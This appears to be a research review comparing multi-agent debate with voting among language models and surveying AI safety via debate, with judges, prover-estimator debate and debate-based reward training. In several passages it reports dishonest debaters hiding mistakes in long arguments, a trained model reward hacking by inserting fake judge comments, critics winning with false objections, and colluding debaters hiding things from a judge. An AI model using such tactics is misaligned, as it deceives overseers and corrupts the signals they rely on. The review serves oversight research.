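Discussion makes the final vote slightly worse. A majority of the three agents is right 64.8% of the time before any exchange, 64.2% after one exchange, and 63.9% after two. Accuracy falls because the agents have all read the same answers and now tend to make the same mistakes. After two exchanges they have written nine answers in total, and a vote among nine independent answers would be right 73.3% of the time.

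### What would have to be different

The result assumes, among other things, that the agents are identical and all read each other. Choi and colleagues show that the average can drift if three agents are arranged in a line and each reads only its neighbours, because the middle agent then has more influence. But the drift can go either way, so changing who reads whom isn't a dependable way to improve accuracy.

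Another assumption is that all agents change their answers equally readily. In the experiments where people estimated calories, those with better first answers changed them less, which moved the group closer to the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proposes producing a similar effect in models by having them state their confidence and giving confident answers more weight. This helps only if the confident agents are right more often. The paper also proposes starting with more varied answers, which makes it more likely that at least one agent has the right answer, but the debate is still a martingale.

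The most important assumption is that an agent only counts answers and learns nothing from the reasoning behind them. Suppose instead that a right answer adds 2 to its count, because its reasoning holds up when other agents check it, while a wrong answer adds 1. In the example, the average belief in the right answer then rises from 60% to 66% after one exchange. The majority is right 72% of the time, compared with 68% for a vote among six independent answers, as many as the debate used. So debate can beat the vote if agents can recognise good reasoning.

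Choi and colleagues found little evidence that discussion improves on a simple vote. They ran five agents on seven sets of questions, with nine versions of debate. On average, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best version of debate and 76.9% with a vote. Llama 3.1-8B scored 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting scored higher even though it used five answers and the best debates used fifteen. Three GPT-4 agents did about equally well with debate and with a vote.

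The martingale doesn't fully explain these results, though. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' individual accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, but on formal logic, Qwen's accuracy fell from 49% after the first exchange to 40% after the fifth. Their record also starts after the first exchange, so it leaves out a larger drop. Qwen agents got 81% of arithmetic questions right alone, but only 54% after reading each other's answers once. Under the theory, that exchange should have had no effect on accuracy.

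The researchers also tried to make debate more likely to reach correct answers. When they froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%, but this method requires already knowing the answers. A practical version lets an agent keep its answer if it matches the majority. That raised Qwen's average in a two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still just below the simple vote.

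### Three agents and three rounds against nine answers

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* ran an equal-budget comparison on 23 open-weight models from 11 developers in September 2026. Each model answered 100 questions of each kind. The table shows average accuracy.

| Questions | One agent | Three agents, three rounds | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
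| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on everything except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. Debate and the vote differed by more than chance would explain only on common-sense questions, where the vote won. The debating agents wrote about as much text as the voters, but they processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because they reread each other's responses.

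Nearly all of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In a test with ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% with no exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed level through five rounds.

During discussion, agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. When the first-round majority was wrong, teams of different models overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Different models make different mistakes, so when the majority is wrong, a mixed team is more likely to include an agent with the right answer.

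In 80 mixed teams of three different models, debate still scored 1.04 points lower than a vote among nine independent answers from the same models. The gap was similar on a second set of questions. The 63.7% figure covers only wrong majorities, not the right ones that debate also overturned. Independent answers from different models already have less correlated errors, and a vote can benefit from that without any discussion.

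Simpler ways of making agents differ didn't help either. Giving each agent a persona, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered accuracy, though less so for more capable models. Three nearly identical personas lowered it more than three very different ones, so the loss seems to come from playing any role at all.

The study also found a technical problem that could mislead other researchers. Debate transcripts grow every round, so some models ran out of room to reply and returned nothing, which counted as a wrong answer. In one comparison, debate at first appeared to trail the vote by 1.84 points. After the researchers gave the models more room, the gap fell to 0.06 points.

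### Majorities and abandoned answers

The count model treats agents as neutral, but real agents may give in to a majority more easily than they should. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested this with puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). Three or four agents had to work out each character's role from a set of statements. They discussed one character at a time and could change their minds after each discussion.

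Agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, but those that started in a wrong majority rarely recovered. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, did so in only 3.6%.

These rates are for individual agents, so they aren't directly comparable with the higher rate at which mixed teams overturned wrong majorities in the September study (63.7%). If two of three agents are wrong and the third keeps the right answer, only one has to switch to overturn the majority. If the two decide independently, at least one switches 57% of the time when each has a 34.4% chance of switching, and 7% of the time when each has a 3.6% chance.

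Even with this pressure, debate improved accuracy on the puzzles. A vote on the agents' first answers was correct on 17% of four-character puzzles, while a vote after debate was correct on 69%. For eight-character puzzles, accuracy rose from 3% to 36%. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the agents' first answers showed no clear majority.

Some of this improvement probably came from the extra steps each agent took. On a four-character puzzle, each agent made an initial proposal, argued about and reconsidered each character, and then gave a final answer. That took about ten steps, compared with one for the first vote. A separate model, such as GPT-5, also broke ties. An equal-budget comparison would have each agent work through the characters one by one, alone, for the same number of steps before voting.

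In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that agents often dropped correct answers after reading wrong ones. They formed ten different teams of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each team's vote before any exchange with its vote after two. The table shows the change in percentage points for five of the teams.

| Team | Common sense | Academic subjects | School maths |
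|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |

All ten teams did worse on common-sense questions after debating, although some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. On school maths, six of the ten improved. The difference may be that arguments about common-sense questions can't be checked the way arithmetic can. For example, one question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and an agent can argue for several of the options, including wearing out, falling apart and disintegrating.

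Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would score a point for each correct answer and nothing for agreement. This didn't reduce the number of correct answers the agents abandoned, and in many cases increased it.

Overall, their agents abandoned more right answers than wrong ones, while the agents in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* did the opposite. The two studies used the same basic procedure but different models, so whether discussion helps or hurts seems to depend a lot on which models take part.

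### Choosing which messages agents see

In an ordinary debate, an agent reads every other response, including several that repeat the same answer. A program could instead select which responses to pass on, much as a forum's ranking rule determines which comments people see.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, tested a method called diversity-aware retention. After each round, a separate filter model reads all the responses and the majority answer. It returns the ID numbers of the responses that disagree most with each other and with the majority, and the program passes those responses to the agents unchanged. The agents also see the previous majority answer and a score for how uncertain each response was.

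In one arithmetic problem, two agents answered 117 and the third gave the correct answer, 124. The two agents kept their wrong answer in an ordinary debate but switched to the correct one when the filter was used.

The table shows average accuracy over six sets of questions, with four agents.

| Model | Ordinary debate | Vote on first answers | Debate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
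| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The filtered debates did best with all four models, but the comparison with the vote isn't fair. The vote used four answers, while the debates used at least twice as many, plus the computation needed for filtering. Nguyen and colleagues also reported each debate's result from the better of its two rounds, which a developer couldn't identify without knowing the correct answers.

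It is also unclear how much the choice of messages mattered. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B scored 46% in an ordinary debate and 80% with the filter. But it scored 73% when the filter kept responses similar to each other, and 75% when it kept the most certain ones. The standard deviation between runs was 6 points, so the differences between the three versions of the filter could be chance. All three produced most of the improvement, so most of it can't have depended on preserving disagreement.

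The case for keeping disagreement is that correlated errors limit what a group gains from extra members, as they do when people make estimates. If the correlation between the agents' errors is 0.5, four agents are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and eight are equivalent to only 1.8. This explains why repeated answers add little, but it doesn't show that agents should give more attention to the minority, which is usually less likely to be right.

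In the three-agent example, suppose a filter shows only one copy of each different answer, and the agents still just count answers. Their average accuracy falls from 60% to 58.7%, because the filter removes the evidence that more agents gave the right answer. Like debate in general, the filter helps only if agents can tell good reasoning from bad. A careful design might show each different argument once, with the number of agents who support it.

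### When discussion does better

The strongest evidence that agents can recognise good reasoning comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*. They took pairs of responses, one with correct reasoning and one with wrong, cut them to the same length and removed every mention of the answer. They showed each response to an agent considering the same question. With both models and both sets of questions they tried, correct reasoning made the right answer more likely than wrong reasoning did. On average, the odds of the right answer were at least about seven times higher. The agents weren't just counting votes, because they couldn't see which answer the reasoning supported.

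Zhao and colleagues also break down a debate's gain over the vote on its first answers:

$$\text{gain} = HR + UI - VL$$

Here $V$ is the share of questions that the vote gets right, $H$ the share where the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and $U$ the share where no agent is right. Debate recovers a fraction $R$ of the questions in $H$, solves a fraction $I$ of those in $U$ and loses a fraction $L$ of those in $V$. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the vote gets 70 right, at least one agent is right on 12 more, and no agent is right on the other 18. If debate recovers five of the 12, solves one of the 18 and loses three of the 70, it scores three points higher than the vote.

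In one test with four agents, at least one agent initially had the right answer to 84.0% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 72.3%. After five rounds of debate, the vote was right on 76.3%, because the group had adopted some correct answers that only a minority held at first. The agents had dropped the other correct minority answers, so the share of questions where any agent was right had fallen to the same 76.3%.

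Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary debate among four agents with a vote among 20 answers, treating the two as equal in budget. The table shows debate's lead over the vote in percentage points.

| Questions | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AMC12) | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| Graduate-level science | +3.2 | +3.8 |
| Moral questions | +20.0 | −1.7 |
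| Chemistry | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| Computer science | −1.7 | +6.7 |
| Accounting | +1.7 | +10.0 |
| Medicine | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| Average | +3.2 | +1.9 |

Debate is ahead on average with both models, but a few large differences account for most of its lead. Without the moral questions, debate's average lead with Qwen drops to 0.8 points. Each of the last five subjects has only 60 questions, so a single question changes the score by 1.7 points. The lead on graduate-level science is the most convincing because it is similar for both models.

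An older and larger model, Llama 3.1-70B, also did slightly better with debate. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, matched methods by estimated running time, including time spent rereading. On 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, answering once scored 64.3%, the best voting setup 68.7% and the best debate setup 70.0%. That debate setup used four agents, and more rounds didn't reliably help.

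Debate's lead of 1.3 points over the vote is small for a test of this size. Debate also had more settings to adjust, so its best result is more likely to be partly due to luck. An alternative called mixture-of-agents scored higher than both, at 71.4%. In this method, several copies of the model answer, several more read those answers and write improved ones, and a last copy combines them. Their prompts stay short because, unlike debaters' prompts, they don't include the whole earlier discussion.

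Some evidence suggests that stronger models benefit more from discussion. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that on legal questions, models with at least 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) generally did better when they had to reach agreement, while models with about 8 billion did better with a vote. The smaller models often settled on the first or most common argument, even if it was wrong.

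Using models from different developers may also help. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tested discussion among Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on four kinds of task: estimating physical quantities, matching experts' evaluations, detecting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger AI agent, and forecasting. On all four, discussion did better than simply combining the models' answers. This fits the 202-question forecasting study, where only groups of different models improved after an exchange, but conflicts with *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, where mixed teams did worse than the vote. Those teams mostly used smaller models, on questions with short, definite answers.

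The case for discussion is strongest when an answer is hard to find but its reasoning is easier to check, as with logic puzzles and advanced science questions, and the agents are capable enough to check it. It is also strong when each agent has documents that the others haven't read. For common-sense questions and school maths, there is little reason to do more than vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites theory on both sides, with the martingale result against discussion and a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the majority under other assumptions.

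A developer could save money by holding a debate only on questions where it is likely to help, but these are hard to identify in advance. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tried to predict them from three independent answers. It could find questions where debate would do no harm, but not those where debate would improve the answer. On average, debate was only slightly better than the vote, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

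Evidence about the strongest current models is thin. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) varies the make-up of debating teams, from three copies of one model to models from different families, but doesn't compare debate with a vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested models as judges of a debate and found a significant improvement for GPT-5.2 but none for three other models. The equal-budget studies by Zhao, Wunderlich and their colleagues, and the one with 23 models, all used open-weight models well behind the best. Stronger models should be better at checking each other's reasoning, but they also make fewer mistakes to correct. Testing whether debate helps them more than a vote would require questions they still often get wrong and the same budget for both methods.

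## Two AI debaters and a judge

In multi-agent debate, models of similar ability settle on an answer among themselves. Judged debate is meant for a harder situation, in which the AI systems know more than the person checking their work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge.

Both debaters state their answers and take turns making short statements, then the judge picks a winner. In training, the verdict is the reward, so one debater gains whatever the other loses. Once trained, a system can answer questions without holding a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty each debater's best strategy.

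Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, not a full list of each place's advantages. But if both debaters are good, each has picked its strongest reply at every turn, so this line is evidence about the ones they left out.

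### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They replace the judge with a program, $H$, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. If Alice makes one statement, $x$, and Bob replies with $y$, then Alice can win on question $q$ if

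$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\, H(q,x,y) = 1$$

In words, some statement exists that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. Each extra turn adds another "some statement exists" or "whatever the reply", and lets the judge settle problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of problem classes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

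Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers 11 below 32 and 8 from 32 up. The true figures are 11 and 7, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice must then divide her 8 between 32–47 and 48–63, and at least one of those figures will be wrong too. After six splits, she is claiming that a single number, such as 63, is prime. The judge only has to check that her figures add up and that 63 is 7 times 9. For a range up to $2^{100}$, which no judge could count through, 100 splits are enough.

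*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can do even less work. It proves that if a debate can decide a problem, it can do so in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

These results assume perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present theirs only as an analogy. In their one experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike debaters who use words, who can lie about almost anything, these agents couldn't lie about a pixel.

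### Hiding a mistake in a long argument

Bob wins the argument about primes because he can tell which half of the range contains the false count. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that they found no remedy for an argument that contains a mistake nobody can locate. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and did find ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater who exploited vague wording had to answer questions about what each statement meant without knowing where the debate had gone next.

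A quick test can show that the product of two big primes isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time if the number is large. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number has no factors below some point and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, the honest one has to guess each time. After ten splits, the chance that the honest debater has guessed right every time is 1 in 1,024.

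Judges might see through this trick, since the honest debater can explain why factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics debates, where dishonest debaters could build such arguments for every question studied. The dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many steps, the debater is either defending a true claim or has collected enough false assumptions to support the answer.

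An honest debater may need a long argument in which every step matters, and a dishonest opponent can then say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. To the judge, this argument looks much like a dishonest one with a hidden mistake, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is right too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few.

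### Giving probabilities to each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too low or too high. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice's reward in that last round is

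$$a\,(v - p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability, $v$ is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and $a$ is 1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, the rules reward Alice in a similar way for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's probabilities, with smaller amounts at stake.

Suppose Alice's argument needs ten claims to be true and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can reject the argument without finding the mistake by saying that each claim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

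Unfortunately, Bob can say the same about a sound argument with ten essential steps, and his probabilities will be off by only 0.1. Honest provers therefore need arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. With ten essential steps, $\rho$ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, $\rho$ is 4, because a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

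An honest prover can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. At a depth of 3, that is 1/256 for the drug studies ($\rho = 4$) and 1/10,000 for the ten essential steps ($\rho = 10$), so the training signal for honesty gets very weak. Another problem is that the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims Alice makes in each round.

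A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The result partly answers Barnes and Christiano. It stops Alice from benefiting by hiding a mistake, but in doing so it also rejects true conclusions that have only fragile arguments. It is not known how many important questions have sturdier arguments.

### Experiments up to 2024

Early tests with language gave mixed results, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and helped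 more when the debaters were more persuasive. But the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly when nothing was hidden from the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters finding the right quotations for the judge, which is useful but is something a search tool could also do.

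### 507 people judge AI debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tests people on facts they are unlikely to know, without hiding any text from them. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Each of the 507 participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read a debate or questioned a single AI consultant, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

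| What people did | Right before | Right after | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Read a debate, then answered about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

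The main result is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, the only statistically significant change in the table (p = 0.028). However, guessing gets half of these questions right, so a group that starts at 41.3% would rise to about 50% just by guessing again. The percentages suggest that this group had 92 people, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. But the people in the last two rows had also read debates before they discussed anything, and they too finished above 50%. Combining the first of those groups with the main one gives 61.3%, which is clearly better than guessing.

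The comparison with consultancy is less convincing. The consultant argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. If it argued for each equally often, a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. So the experiment shows that people couldn't tell an honest consultant from a dishonest one, but not that a consultant free to choose its answer would be no help. After talking to the consultant, people were more confident but no more accurate.

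### Votes and discussion among judges

The researchers also combined the judgements of people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, the result was right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before. One judge who is 95% confident then outvotes two who are 40% and 45% confident. This weighting makes sense because confident judges were more often right. Of those who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were correct.

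The judges did not need to confer to vote. If three people were each right 61.3% of the time and their errors were unrelated, their majority would be right 67% of the time, so the result is about what we would expect from independent votes.

Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after they talked about the debate in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Navajas and colleagues had used a similar format in Buenos Aires and found large gains from a minute's discussion. People in that study could combine different things they knew about the Eiffel Tower, whereas everyone in these groups had just read the same debate about a subject that most of them knew nothing about.

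### AI judges

The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no particular beliefs to start with.

| Judge | Before | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, are statistically significant. Most of these facts were probably in the large models' training data, so a debate gave them little new information and could still mislead them. Consultancy also lowered accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

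To make the test more like the one with people, the researchers instructed the judge models to start from a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no significant difference to three other models. The researchers told the judges both to keep to their assigned view and to change it if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model interpreted conflicting instructions.

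Juries made of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had the same weakness as other groups of identical models. In juries of three, judges in the minority changed their answers in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges abandoned 25.8% of their correct answers but corrected 17.7% of their wrong ones. Making the jury agree on a verdict lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

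In mixed juries, the researchers gave each of seven judges a persona and one of five models, chosen at random. Discussing the debate raised these juries' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of juries made up of seven copies of one model fell slightly. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't say which helped. They also didn't test a simple vote among different models, which might have done just as well.

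### Debate as a reward signal

In training, the judge's verdict becomes the debater's reward, so a judge who often approves wrong answers teaches the debater to give them. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate makes those verdicts more accurate. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer argued alone. It always defended an answer it had chosen, which makes the condition fairer than consultancy with assigned sides.

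The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions and so penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

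| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

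Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to recognise wrong solutions better than the unaided judge does, and the judge has to check what the critic says. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the proposer, but in 16% to 31% when there was also a critic. It had started summarising the disagreement instead of checking who was right. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so these results can't show whether one condition would be enough.

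### Training with debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model on the judge's verdicts. A model hacks its reward when it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The researchers withheld the right answers from both models, but could use them to see when the rewards stopped matching the truth.

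In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution and received a reward equal to the share of eight verdicts in her favour. With debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and received the remaining share.

The baseline model soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of its accuracy. At its best, the model trained with debate solved 74.7% of new problems, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with the right answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two.

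The two-point gain is small. It is more useful that debate training lasts longer before things go wrong, since someone without the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, to keep training stable, and spent half of each batch on Bob. Both choices would slow Alice's progress and might also slow her cheating. A baseline trained at the same low rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning.

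Another of their results casts some doubt on the idea that the truth is easier to defend. In a separate test, they rewarded Bob according to the real answers. He learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but made slow progress when the reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also found that debate training made solutions more accurate, but there the critic learned to win with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that study were too easy for the models at the start.

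### Looking for the crux together

Debaters with fixed positions can't admit that their opponent is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a format that lets debaters change their answers. It used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. In each of up to five turns, each model identified the crux, the specific premise or step behind the disagreement, and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. A much weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

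| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Joint search for the crux | 62.1% |
| The better of the two strong models, alone | 64.6% |

The joint search beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two models was always right, so a judge who chose between them at random would score 50%, and the debates did no better than that. The joint search also did slightly worse than the stronger model alone.

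The judge hardly affected the result. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues report, the judge accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Nearly all the remaining errors were therefore what they call agreement traps, in which the model that was right switched to the other's wrong answer. When GPT-4o was one of the pair, it switched sides in 86% of its recorded moves (50% towards the right answer and 36% away from it). For that pair, showing the judge two independent arguments worked better than the joint search (59.3% against 56.5%).

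Pairs that are good at judging their own confidence gain more from the joint search. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 67.6% together, compared with 64.9% for Kimi alone. With the weakest judges, the joint search beat debate by an average of 6.3 points, but stronger judges did 3 or 4 points better with debate.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, but debate is meant for cases where they may not be. If both models are inclined to hide something, letting them agree on an answer leaves no opponent with a reason to expose it.

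### Who speaks second

In a debate where speakers take turns, the second speaker has an advantage. Over three rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's statements, but the first speaker can't answer the second's last statement.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared this format with simultaneous turns, in which each debater sees only the earlier rounds. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, debated 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. When the models took turns, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second. The questions had no right answers, so this result measures persuasion and doesn't show how often the order of speaking would lead a judge to the wrong answer.

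This order effect is the opposite of the early-arrival advantage on forums, because a debate judge votes only once, at the end. But the earlier result from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* shows that the last speaker doesn't always benefit. The direction of the effect may depend on the judge and the format, so it would be risky to correct for it by subtracting a fixed advantage.

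When debaters make their statements simultaneously, neither statement in a round replies to the other, so the researchers can better correct for order by showing the judge each round both ways. Suppose a judge picks the correct side 70% of the time when it appears second and 50% when it appears first. If the judge sees each debate in both orders, accuracy averages 60% whichever side is correct, so neither debater gains from its position. The judge still makes just as many mistakes, though, and has to judge every debate twice. The researchers can't swap the order when debaters take turns, because a reply would then appear before the statement it answers.

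Order matters among jurors as well. In the AI juries, the program showed the first round of arguments in one order and the second round in the reverse order. With seven jurors, the one in place $k$ moves to place $8-k$, so everyone's average position is 4.

Carro and colleagues also found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended a view they already held, which somewhat supports the claim that lying is harder. But when debaters could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited their description of the judge, even if it contradicted their own earlier answers.

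### What more turns add

Extra turns have rarely helped judges in experiments so far, although in theory each one lets a judge settle harder questions. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate worked, the judges gave the same verdict as with rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, and their scores were no worse. Nearly all the benefit of debate in these pairings therefore came from one good criticism.

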